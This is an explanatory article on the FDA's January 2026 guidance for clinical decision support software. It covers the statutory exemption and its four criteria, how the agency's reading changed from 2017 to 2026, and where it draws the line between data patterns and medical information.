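# The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software

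## The legal exemption for clinical decision support software

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives information or recommendations that help someone decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat a patient's illness. In the United States, some CDS software counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and devices, may require the developer to get permission before selling it. Other CDS software falls outside device regulation because in 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an FDA guidance document that replaced a September 2022 version, explains how the agency interprets those criteria. The FDA issued it on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a small correction, which is the current version.

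The term CDS is broad. In a 2014 report that the FDA still cites, federal agencies applied it to alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, standard sets of orders for a given condition, summaries of patient data, documentation templates and tools that help with diagnosis.

A drug-interaction alert is a common example of clinical decision support. When a physician orders a new drug in a patient's electronic record, the software checks it against the patient's listed medicines using a table of known interactions. If it finds a match, it shows a warning before the order goes through. The warning influences the treatment decision, but the physician makes it and can cancel the order, choose another drug or proceed anyway, perhaps because the patient has stopped taking the older medicine and the list is out of date.

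### When software is a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, defines a device as an instrument, machine, "contrivance" or similar article with one of several medical purposes. The relevant purpose for CDS software is diagnosing disease or other conditions, or curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition isn't limited to hardware, and the FDA has long applied it to programs that run on an ordinary computer. An interaction alert is meant to help treat patients, so on a plain reading it is a device unless an exclusion applies. The last sentence of the definition excludes the software functions described in section 520(o), which Congress added in 2016.

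This definition depends on a product's intended use, meaning its general purpose. According to the FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for developers, intended use is the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. The evidence for that intent can be what those people write or say about the product, how they designed it, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. A developer's private decision that a product is not medical is therefore not enough. A small-print disclaimer of medical use would also do little to exclude a program that a company built around chemotherapy regimens and sells to cancer clinics.

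Intended use also explains why two products with similar technology can have different legal status. Software that analyzes an image of the retina to decide whether to unlock a door is not a device, in one of the FDA's examples. Similar software sold to detect eye disease would be a device.

### What device status costs a developer

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how much premarket review, the agency's examination of a device before it may be sold, a product must go through. Most Class I devices, the lowest-risk ones, need none. The others generally take one of three routes:

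- In a 510(k) notification, the usual route for Class II, the developer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
- A De Novo request is for a novel device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate, and a successful one creates a new device type that later developers can use as theirs.
- Premarket approval, the route for most high-risk Class III devices, is the most demanding, and the developer has to submit clinical data to support its claims.

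The application fees alone differ by a factor of more than twenty. For the year that began on October 1, 2026, the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists standard fees of $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for premarket approval. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of those amounts. A developer unsure whether its product is a device can request a formal answer for $8,596.

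For most companies, the time and evidence required are probably a greater burden than the fee. The FDA aims to decide a De Novo request within 150 review days, according to its *De Novo Classification Request*, but the count stops while the developer answers a formal request for more information, and the developer has up to 180 days to answer. The De Novo request must include performance testing, clinical data where relevant, and a comparison of the probable benefits and risks.

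Manufacturers' duties continue after the product is on sale. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, they must register with the agency every year (most pay $13,785 to do so), list their devices and follow labeling rules. They must also run a quality system covering design, manufacture and servicing, under rules that have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2, 2026. They must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and certain malfunctions.

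A developer whose software is exempt has none of these obligations. The exemption removes the reporting duty as well as the premarket review that people usually focus on. If an exempt interaction alert fails to appear and a patient is harmed, device law does not require the developer to tell the FDA.

### The four criteria

Section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the slides for a public FDA webinar, lists the five kinds of software function that section 520(o) removes from the device definition. Four are administrative software such as billing and scheduling, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and software that stores or displays test results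 without interpreting them. The fifth, clinical decision support (CDS), is broader than the others because it includes software that analyzes a patient's information and recommends what to do.

In the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, the CDS exemption is one long sentence, made up of an exception for certain kinds of input and then three purposes joined by the word "and". The FDA breaks the sentence into four numbered criteria:

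1. The developer must not intend the function to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test run on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system (equipment such as the sensors that record a heart tracing).
2. The developer must intend the function to display, analyze or print medical information, whether about a particular patient or of a general kind, such as peer-reviewed clinical studies and practice guidelines.
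3. The developer must intend it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about the prevention, diagnosis or treatment of a disease or condition.
4. The developer must intend it to enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on any of them in diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

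A function must meet all four criteria to be exempt, and the FDA calls one that does "Non-Device CDS". A function that fails any one is outside the exemption, however harmless it may be.

The four criteria cover what goes into the software, what it is for, who uses it, and whether that person can check the reasoning, but none mentions risk. Congress addressed risk separately, through two safeguards. The first lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, bring an exempt function back under device regulation after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To do so, the Secretary must issue a proposed order with the supporting evidence, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and then issue a final order. The second preserves the power to regulate software that meets the legal test for Class III, the highest-risk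 class.

The interaction alert can meet all four criteria fairly easily. It meets Criterion 1 because it uses a medication list and a table of known interactions, not images or signals. Both are medical information, which satisfies Criterion 2. It meets Criterion 3 because it warns a physician or pharmacist about treatment. Criterion 4 depends on how the developer built the alert. An alert that names both drugs, describes the interaction and shows where the information came from gives the physician something to review, but a red box reading only "do not prescribe" does not. The FDA includes drug-interaction notifications among its examples of exempt functions, provided they also meet Criterion 4, and recommends a direct link to a trusted, current source.

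Fairly small changes in what software does can affect whether it is exempt, as two of the FDA's examples about the heart drug digoxin show. Software that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin can be exempt. But software is a device if it uses the patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and blood level of digoxin to estimate the likelihood of poisoning, and then indicates the antidote for patients at high risk. The FDA considers it a device because its output is a specific diagnosis or directive and the decision is urgent.

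### One product, several functions

The law applies the exemption to each software function, meaning one distinct purpose of a product. Hospital software usually has many functions. For example, a package might schedule appointments, issue interaction alerts and analyze heart tracings for irregular rhythms. The scheduling tool falls under the administrative exclusion, and the alerts fall under the CDS exemption if they are well built. The rhythm analysis is a device function because it analyzes a signal from the body.

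Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may not regulate the first two functions as devices merely because they come in the same package as the third. But it may consider how they affect the third, the device function, when it judges whether that function is safe and effective. For instance, if the rhythm analysis used the same medication list as the alert, reviewers could ask what happens when that list is wrong. Developers therefore usually have to consider whether each function is a device, rather than the product as a whole, and they start the FDA's online questionnaire again for each one.

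### Three possible outcomes

Answering the questions for a function leads to one of three results, which the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* lists in a table.

Some software functions are not devices, so device requirements do not apply to them. These include Non-Device CDS and software that never had a medical purpose.

A software function may meet the definition of a device but fall under enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA does not currently intend to enforce device requirements against it. The agency usually justifies this by the software's lower risk, and Congress expressly preserved this power in section 520(o). The 2026 guidance applies enforcement discretion to certain functions that offer the clinician a single recommendation, such as one specific antibiotic, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. A developer may notice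 little day-to-day difference from being exempt, but its legal position is weaker because it relies on the agency's stated plans rather than on a statutory exemption.

The function may instead be a device on which the FDA focuses its oversight, which brings the costs described above. The FDA gives the example of software that analyzes a patient's medical information to detect stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and sounds an alarm. This software fails Criteria 3 and 4, even if its inputs are ordinary entries in the medical record.

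A software function that fails the CDS criteria is a device only if it also has a medical purpose under section 201(h) and none of the other four exclusions applies to it. The medical purpose of CDS software is rarely in doubt, so whether it is a device depends largely on the four CDS criteria.

### What a guidance document is

The wording of the four criteria is law, which only Congress can change, but their meaning is less settled. The Act does not explain alongside the criteria what makes a series of measurements a "pattern", or how much a clinician must be able to see to "independently review" a recommendation. The FDA fills such gaps with guidance documents, which describe the agency's current thinking for the companies it regulates and its own staff.

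Guidance does not have the force of law. The FDA states that the document creates no rights for anyone and "is not binding on FDA or the public". When the agency writes that a developer "should" do something, it is making a recommendation. A developer may take a different approach that satisfies the statute and regulations.

Developers can depart from the guidance, but doing so is risky because the FDA also decides which products to pursue, and a developer who rejects its reading of the statute has to be ready to defend another one. Most will presumably prefer to stay within the published examples. The guidance doesn't bind the FDA either, and the agency can revise it. It did so in January 2026 without any change in the statute, so it now treats some software differently under criteria whose wording has stayed the same since 2016.

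### Software for patients and caregivers

Criterion 3 limits the exemption to software for health care professionals (HCPs). The FDA interprets that term broadly to include anyone whom a state, territory or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. This covers nurses, pharmacists, dentists, physical therapists, clinical social workers and technologists as well as physicians.

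The exemption covers software for health care professionals, not for patients or the relatives who care for them. If a company offers the same drug interaction checker to pharmacists and to the public, only the pharmacists' version can qualify as Non-Device CDS. The FDA considers software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations of this kind to be a device. It gives the example of a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from the carbohydrates in a meal, the blood glucose reading before it and the exercise the patient expects to do. That program fails Criterion 3 because its user is the patient, and Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical.

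The restriction fits the way Congress wrote the exemption. Criterion 4 relies on a trained person who can review the basis for a recommendation and reject it before it affects the patient. A patient using an insulin calculator at home has no such person available. Before bringing an exempt function back under regulation, the Secretary must also consider, among other factors, who the intended user is and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for what the software provides.

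Not every consumer health app has to go through premarket review. Section 520(o) separately excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, whoever uses it. For other software, the FDA continues to apply its older digital health policies, including those on mobile medical apps and low-risk wellness products, and under some of these it does not enforce device requirements. An interaction checker for the public might well benefit from such a policy, but its developer would be relying on the FDA's choice not to enforce the requirements, while the developer of the pharmacists' version could rely on the statute.

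## How the FDA's reading changed from 2017 to 2026

### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

In December 2017, a year after the Cures Act became law, the FDA first tried to explain the exemption in a draft guidance called *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*. The draft dealt with software for patients as well as professionals. Because the exemption doesn't cover patients' software, the FDA proposed enforcement discretion for programs that let patients or caregivers review the basis for a recommendation, much as Criterion 4 requires for professionals.

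A draft guidance is a proposal that the FDA publishes for comment and may then change or abandon. After reading the comments on the first draft, the agency issued a second on September 27, 2019, and removed the word "patient" from the title. The second draft, which FDA officials described at a public webinar in October 2022, sorted decision support software into exempt functions, devices under enforcement discretion and devices that the agency would actively oversee.

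Enforcement discretion depended on risk, which is not one of the four criteria. To judge risk, the FDA borrowed a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body through which regulators from several countries coordinate their rules. The framework is based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the decision, from informing it to making the diagnosis. The 2019 draft was lenient toward software that only informs the care of a non-serious condition, the lowest level on both scales. Such software could qualify for enforcement discretion even if physicians couldn't review its reasoning, so an opaque tool that suggested hay fever remedies to physicians would probably have qualified. A similar tool for patients could qualify only if they could review the basis for its suggestions.

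The FDA received 67 sets of comments on the second draft. Some commenters wanted the enforcement policy broadened and others wanted it narrowed. Commenters also asked how a "signal" differed from "medical information", how the risk framework applied, and how a developer could explain machine-learning software well enough for it to be exempt.

### The 2022 guidance

The final guidance of September 28, 2022, contained neither the risk framework nor the enforcement policy. At the webinar three weeks later, Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said that the document covered only the statutory criteria and that the agency's older enforcement policies remained in place. This explains the document's scope but not why the FDA dropped a policy it had proposed three years earlier, and the officials offered no other reason.

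The final guidance dropped the most specific protection that patients' software had been offered. As Foley & Lardner's *Developers Take Note* pointed out, the 2019 draft had addressed software for patients and caregivers, while the final guidance referred developers of such software to existing digital health policies. Under one of those policies, according to Jessica Paulsen, another FDA official at the webinar, the agency doesn't enforce device requirements against software that helps patients manage their own condition without giving specific treatment suggestions. But developers of an app that did suggest a treatment, even for a minor ailment and with its reasons shown, could no longer expect the policy proposed in the drafts.

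The 2026 guidance did not restore that policy. Its paragraph on patients and caregivers is nearly identical to the one in the 2022 guidance. In both, the FDA promises to add examples to its older policies as software for these users "continues to evolve".

For professionals' software, the largest change in 2022 was to Criterion 3, which covers software that supports or provides "recommendations". The FDA now interpreted this to mean software that:

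- provides information and options to a health care professional;
- does not provide a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive;
- is not meant to support time-critical decisions; and
- is not meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment.

The agency also classed a risk score, or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, as a specific output. Under this reading, software could meet Criterion 3 if it listed three suitable antibiotics, but not if it named the best one or showed a physician only that a patient had a 12% risk of heart disease.

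Law firms told their clients that the FDA had changed course. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* described the new interpretation of the exemption as significantly narrower than the draft's, and McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) warned that it was a sign that the FDA would regulate more products. The FDA disputed this. When a caller at the webinar asked whether products already on the market would get a grace period, O'Leary replied that the guidance had not turned any non-device into a device. He said the Cures Act had drawn the line in 2016 and the FDA had applied it consistently since.

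O'Leary was right as a matter of law, since neither draft had exempted anything. But for three years the 2019 draft was the best available evidence of how the FDA understood the statute, and developers presumably planned around it. Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* described the practical effect more accurately, noting that many functions the FDA would have left unregulated under the draft might now come under its oversight.

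### Why the FDA narrowed the exemption

The FDA based its new reading of Criterion 3 mainly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. This bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. According to the 2022 guidance, automation bias may be more likely when software presents one selected answer, because the user tends to accept it without considering other information. A list reminds the user that there are alternatives. The guidance added that urgency makes the problem worse by leaving too little time to consider anything else.

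The FDA concluded from this that software which gives a single answer, or addresses an urgent decision, directs the clinician to a specific action and substitutes for the clinician's judgment. In the FDA's view, such software therefore does not provide "recommendations" as the Act uses the word.

The psychological claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish the legal conclusion by itself. The Act's test is based on what the developer intends the software to do, whereas automation bias concerns how people react to it, sometimes against the developer's wishes. A company could sincerely intend its single suggestion as a starting point for discussion. The FDA would presumably answer that a developer who designs software in a way that encourages deference can't disclaim the result. But the evidence the FDA cited was thin. Even its 2026 text cites just one conference paper, published in 2004,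 to support its account of automation bias.

The officials at the webinar denied being hostile to advanced software. O'Leary said that even deep neural networks, which are among the hardest algorithms to explain, could meet the criteria. He called the guidance's examples a roadmap for developers who wanted to keep their software outside device regulation.

### The objection that the FDA had rewritten the law

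The Act does not specify how many options software must offer or how quickly the clinician must decide. Critics of the 2022 guidance therefore accused the FDA of adding conditions that Congress did not write.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, made this case in a formal petition in February 2023. It claimed that the guidance exceeded the agency's authority, violated federal law and would harm patients by discouraging innovation (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). The Coalition argued that Congress had already excluded software that makes recommendations to physicians and lets them see how it reached them. It accused the FDA of an "end run around" the Act, as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Industry Group Petitions FDA to Withdraw CDS*. Thompson, who filed the petition, is a lawyer at that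 firm.

According to MedTech Dive, the Coalition asked the FDA to rescind the guidance and issue a new one clarifying that software should be able to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that a time-critical decision should not automatically make the software a device. But MedTech Dive also found companies that welcomed the clarity, including Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions from heart tracings.

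Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician and then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, took up the criticism in a letter to FDA Commissioner Robert Califf dated April 17, 2024. He accused the agency of ignoring Congress and expanding its own authority (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He objected that the FDA had identified no specific safety problem and had not shown that the software was reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. He also worried about small medical practices that had built their own tools and had never dealt with the FDA.

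The test of serious consequences applies only when the FDA uses the Act's procedure to bring an exempt function back under regulation. Software that fails one of the four criteria was never exempt, so the FDA can regulate it without meeting that test. But Cassidy had a point, because the FDA could read the criteria narrowly enough to regulate software that it would otherwise have to bring back through that procedure.

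Cassidy's summary of the law was also closer to the FDA's than the rest of his letter suggests. He wrote that Congress had exempted software that "supplements and does not direct" a provider's care, which is very similar to the FDA's rule against directing a professional's judgment. They disagreed about whether a single recommendation or an urgent one counts as directing. Cassidy asked what evidence the FDA had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. If the FDA had good evidence that single recommendations mislead clinicians, its reading of what "direct" means in practice would be easier to defend.

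Critics also objected to the procedure. Cassidy asked why the FDA had made a major policy shift through guidance instead of a formal regulation, which would have required public comment. The FDA had taken comments on both drafts, but the Coalition argued more precisely that the final text differed so much from the 2019 draft that the public had never had a chance to comment on what the FDA adopted.

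The FDA denied the petition on January 17, 2025, almost two years after receiving it and three days before President Trump's second term began. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency said its interpretation followed the plain language of the statute, relying in particular on the plural "recommendations". The agency responded to the charge that it was impeding innovation by saying that innovation "is meaningless" without assurance that the resulting devices are safe and effective.

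On the same day, the FDA rejected a second petition, from July 2023, which claimed that the guidance violated the First Amendment by restricting physicians' professional speech. The FDA disagreed that the software's outputs were protected speech and said the guidance would survive constitutional review even if they were.

### The release of January 6, 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, less than a year after defending it. The agency's leaders were at the Consumer Electronics Show at the time, as Faegre Drinker (2026) noted. On the same day, the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products, such as fitness wearables. That policy now allows some wearables to estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without being regulated as medical devices, if the maker intends the readings only for wellness and meets several other conditions.

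Commissioner Marty Makary announced both documents in a video, saying they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The decision support guidance barely mentions AI, listing it among the methods a developer might describe to clinicians. In posts on X, Makary promised that the FDA would get out of the way of decision support tools that doctors find useful.

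The agency had not asked for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger considered unusual for changes that were more than minor. According to a table at the back of the current text, the FDA issued the January revisions under its "Level 2" procedures. These are for guidance that makes at most minor changes in interpretation or policy, and let the agency publish first and take comments afterward. The public can comment at any time, but the FDA might not act on comments until it next revises the document. National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026) observed that opponents could try to use the missing comment period against the new policy.

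Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found useful clarifications but no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because many existing policies remained. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA was reading the exemption more broadly, and wondered whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety.

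The FDA moved about halfway toward the Coalition's two requests, which are a reasonable measure of the change. It now lets some software recommend a single option through enforcement discretion, but still maintains that such software fails Criterion 3. It conceded less on urgent decisions. Time pressure no longer counts against software under Criterion 3, but the FDA still holds that software for time-critical decisions fails Criterion 4, and so remains a device, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

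### The correction of January 29

The January 6 text mistakenly kept one reference to time pressure, which the FDA had meant to remove from its reading of Criterion 3. On January 8, the law firm Polsinelli suggested in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) that the remaining reference might have been an oversight.

The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29. According to the table at the back of the new text, the reissue made a minor correction on pages 13 and 14, deleting a reference to time-critical decision-making so that the text matches the January 6 update.

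The table doesn't quote the deleted words, but they were probably the 2022 guidance's references to time-critical decisions. In 2022, the passage now on page 13 said that software offering a list of options met Criterion 3 as long as it wasn't intended to support time-critical decisions or to replace or direct the professional's judgment. The current sentence mentions only the professional's judgment. The passage on Criterion 4, now on page 14, reminded readers in 2022 that time-critical software also failed Criterion 3. That reminder no longer mentions time.

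The correction makes little practical difference. For example, software that gives an emergency physician a ranked list of treatments for a patient in shock arguably failed both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4 under the January 6 wording. It now meets Criterion 3 but still fails Criterion 4 if the physician has no time to review the basis for the list. The correction did remove an inconsistency, so legal commentary from early January is out of date on that point.

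### The FDA's explanation in March

The FDA presented the guidance to industry in an online town hall on March 11, 2026. Its officials had taken live questions in 2022, but this time the moderator read out frequently asked ones. Faruq and Deoras confirmed that time pressure now matters only under Criterion 4. Deoras added that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that software predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail Criterion 4. O'Leary had given similar answers about emergency departments in 2022. The FDA didn't say in either year how many hours a clinician needs.

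Hospitals appear to like the new policy on single recommendations. The American Hospital Association, or AHA, has asked the FDA to adopt it permanently.

### The 2022 and 2026 texts compared

The table lists the main differences between the 2022 guidance and the text of January 29, 2026.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns (Criterion 1) | Repeated measurements form a pattern | Same, but readings taken at separate visits generally do not |
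| Medical information (Criterion 2) | What clinicians normally discuss, with well-understood relevance | Need not be commonly discussed if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Single recommendation (Criterion 3) | Fails | Fails, but enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Risk scores (Criterion 3) | Fail | Statement deleted; enforcement discretion for some scores |
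| Time-critical decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under Criterion 3 | Discussed under Criterion 4 |
| Explaining the software (Criterion 4) | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user |

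## What information exempt software may use

Criteria 1 and 2 limit the information that exempt software may use. The FDA reads them as a pair, with Criterion 1 describing the data that devices use and Criterion 2 the data that exempt software uses. For example, in a blood potassium test, a laboratory instrument produces an electrical response from the patient's sample, and software converts that response into a result, such as 4.0 millimoles per liter. That software fails Criterion 1 because it processes a signal from a diagnostic test. The result is medical information, so another program can read it from the patient's record and warn a physician about a risky prescription without failing either criterion.

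### Images and signals

The FDA generally counts a picture as a medical image if it comes from an imaging system, such as a CT scanner or an ultrasound machine, or if someone took it for a medical purpose, such as a dermatologist photographing a rash. An ordinary picture also becomes a medical image when software analyzes it for a medical purpose. At the FDA's October 2022 webinar, agency official Sonja Fulmer gave the example of software that analyzes a smartphone photo of a mole to determine whether the mole is benign or malignant. That software fails Criterion 1, regardless of why the patient took the photo.

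A signal usually comes from an in vitro diagnostic test or a signal acquisition system. In a diagnostic test, the signal is the electrical or light response that the instrument picks up before there is a result to report. A signal acquisition system measures something inside, attached to or outside the body for a medical purpose. The FDA includes in this category the leads that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), or heart tracing, as well as scanners and the collection of tissue or blood samples.

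In 2026 the FDA added that signal acquisition systems measure the body "through continuous, near-continuous, or otherwise streaming measurement" (quoted by Gonzalez and Newberger). Faruq and Deoras introduced this phrase with "for example" when they presented the guidance in March, so equipment that takes one reading at a time can probably still be a signal acquisition system.

The FDA notes that activity monitors sold for non-medical purposes aren't devices. The 2022 text already contained this passage, although Cooley linked it to the agency's growing interest in wearables. Exempt software can also use some data from activity monitors. In one of the FDA's examples, a program takes the age and average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease and lists follow-up options, such as an office visit or a breathing test. The FDA treats this program as exempt if it also explains its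 output well enough to meet Criterion 4. The step count presumably begins as a stream of motion-sensor readings, but the program receives only the daily average.

### Why interpreting a signal counts as analyzing it

The Act does not exempt software that a developer intends to "acquire, process, or analyze" an image or signal. In the FDA's view, software that interprets the clinical implications or relevance of a signal, pattern or image fails this requirement, Criterion 1. That includes a program that receives a finished heart tracing from another company's device and only works out what the tracing means for the patient.

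The agency doesn't explain its reasoning at length, but its reading is natural, since most people would say that working out what a tracing means is analyzing it. The opposite reading would also let a company sell a diagnostic program without regulation by selling it separately from the recorder, even though the program is more likely than the recorder to mislead a physician.

Two of the FDA's cancer examples show how a program's input can determine whether it is a device. The first program reads a variant call format file, which lists where a patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence, and recommends FDA-approved treatments. Another company's machine has already done the sequencing. Jessica Paulsen said at the FDA webinar that this program meets Criterion 3 because it supports the clinician with recommendations. It is a device only because its input fails Criterion 1 and therefore Criterion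 2.

In the second example, a clinician types in the result of an FDA-authorized test for EGFR gene mutations, which help determine how some lung cancers are treated. The program identifies approved treatments for patients with that result. The FDA lists this program as exempt, provided it meets Criterion 4.

Both programs use mutations to recommend a drug. The EGFR test has already established which mutation the patient has, and the FDA specifies that the patient must have the same condition for which the test was validated. With the variant file, however, the software must determine which of the patient's many variants matter.

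The same division applies to images and heart tracings. A radiologist's written finding of a suspicious breast lesion is medical information, and so is a clinician's note that an ECG shows an irregular rhythm. Exempt software may also use a summary from a legally marketed image-analysis program, such as the number of places it marked on a scan. In practice, a clinician or a regulated device has to interpret the raw data before exempt software can use the result. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on the accuracy of that interpretation. If the radiologist missed a lesion, exempt software that uses the report will miss it too.

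Strong evidence that software works doesn't help it meet Criterion 1. At the March 2026 town hall, the moderator asked about software, validated in a peer-reviewed study, that analyzes a short voice recording and makes recommendations about mental illness. Deoras replied that it would likely fail Criteria 1 and 2, and compared it to an existing example of software that analyzes coughs to diagnose bronchitis. But if a psychiatrist hears the same patient and writes "slow, flat speech" in the record, exempt software could presumably use that note as a symptom.

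### When repeated readings become a pattern

Criterion 1 also excludes patterns. The FDA defines a pattern broadly, as any set of two or more measurements, including repeated ones, that record a signal or come from signal acquisition equipment. In applying this definition, the FDA looks at how often the measurements occur. It treats a single, clinically meaningful result as medical information and "more continuous sampling" of the same thing as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between the two. Two blood pressure readings that a nurse took a year apart would therefore not count as a pattern, although they fit the literal definition.

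The agency's examples give a rough idea of which information exempt software may use. The table lists them approximately from least to most continuous, except genetic data, which comes last because it has no time component.

| Input | The FDA's treatment under Criterion 1 |
|---|---|
| One blood pressure reading | Medical information |
| Routine vital signs from separate visits | Generally not a pattern |
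| Daily blood chemistry results for a hospital patient | Not a pattern |
| Daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, including from a wearable | Not a pattern |
| Repeated troponin tests over 24 hours | Pattern |
| Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings | Pattern |
| Readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes | Pattern |
| Five consecutive intervals between heartbeats | Pattern |
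| ECG waveform | Pattern |
| Genetic sequence or file of variants | Pattern |

Exempt software can clearly use a single blood pressure reading. Software inside the cuff performs a device function when it turns a physical measurement into a number, but clinicians write down and discuss results such as 120/80 from a legally marketed cuff. Exempt software could also compare a patient's blood pressure at the last four appointments and list treatment options without analyzing a pattern.

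A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings are a pattern because the monitor samples glucose repeatedly through the day and night. The 30-minute example suggests that a developer can't meet Criterion 1 by using only some of the readings, since software that checks the monitor's output every 30 minutes for low blood sugar still fails it.

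Even a very short ECG recording can be a pattern, because the waveform consists of many successive measurements of the heart's electrical activity. Five intervals between heartbeats usually last only a few seconds, but the FDA says they form a pattern because the equipment takes them so frequently. They are still a pattern when the software gets them from the patient's medical record and isn't connected to the heart monitor.

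Genome sequencing fits the definition of a pattern less clearly, because a person's inherited DNA hardly changes and one sample may be enough for a lifetime. The repetition happens inside the machine, which detects fluorescent signals from tagged pieces of DNA and converts them into a sequence. The FDA counts the sequence as a pattern. It also counts files that list only the variants, or only those associated with disease, so filtering genetic data in this way doesn't turn it into medical information.

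The examples in the middle of the table are the hardest to reconcile. Daily readings are allowed but hourly readings are not, which suggests a cutoff somewhere in between. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, is normally measured only a few times a day, each time with a separate laboratory test. But the FDA says that software analyzes a pattern if it uses troponin results over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack, perhaps because the estimate depends on how the level rises and falls. Yet the program in the daily wearable example predicts whether a heart failure patient will need to be hospitalized, which presumably also depends on changes over time. Paulsen said in 2022 that this program met Criteria 1 and 2, though it is a device for other reasons.

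Jason Brooke, a caller to the same FDA webinar, asked when a set of separate results becomes a pattern. Brendan O'Leary answered that the agency had set no single cutoff because conditions and situations vary so much. As a rule of thumb, he suggested considering what clinicians might say to each other in a hallway conversation. They might well mention that a patient's blood pressure is increasing, but it would be less normal for them to analyze hundreds or thousands of readings.

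The FDA's distinction works for its daily and hourly examples but not very well for cases between them. A patient who uses a home blood pressure cuff twice a day for a month produces about 60 readings. Physicians often discuss the average of such readings but wouldn't list all 60. A nurse who checks a hospital patient every four hours also produces data that falls between the FDA's two examples.

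### Whether the 2026 wording moved the line

The 2026 guidance added that "discrete, episodic, or intermittent point-in-time physiological measurements" are generally not a pattern by themselves. The FDA's example is routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters.

Gonzalez and Newberger saw this as more a clarification than a real change, since the 2022 text already recognized a continuum. FDA officials agreed, saying in March that the updates "do not fundamentally change" the agency's understanding of Criterion 1. The older examples support this view. In 2022 the FDA's list of exempt software already included a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. O'Leary also assumed, in the remark about rising blood pressure, that clinicians compare at least two readings.

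Still, a clarification can help a company decide whether to build a product. The National Law Review complained that the 2022 text gave no meaningful direction on how many blood pressure results software could analyze, or how frequent they could be. Some examples and an official's spoken remarks suggested that a developer could compare readings from several visits, but the literal definition of "pattern" suggested otherwise. The guidance now includes a sentence that covers such a product almost exactly.

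The new sentence leaves the harder cases open. The words "generally" and "by themselves" allow the FDA to reach a different conclusion about a particular product. Readings that a nurse takes every four hours might count as routine vital signs at separate encounters, or as something close to continuous monitoring. The troponin example has also become harder to explain, because a few blood tests over a day closely resemble intermittent measurements.

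Some legal commentary overstates or oversimplifies the change. Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA Continues to Ease Regulatory Hurdles for Wearable Health Products* presents the contrast between one glucose test and a continuous monitor as new, but the FDA drew it in 2022 in nearly the same words. Another law firm's summary, AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, contrasts repeated measurements with "single, point-in-time measurements", but the new sentence also allows some repeated ones. The summary also says that software relying solely on discrete measurements generally qualifies as exempt, even though such software must still meet the other three criteria.

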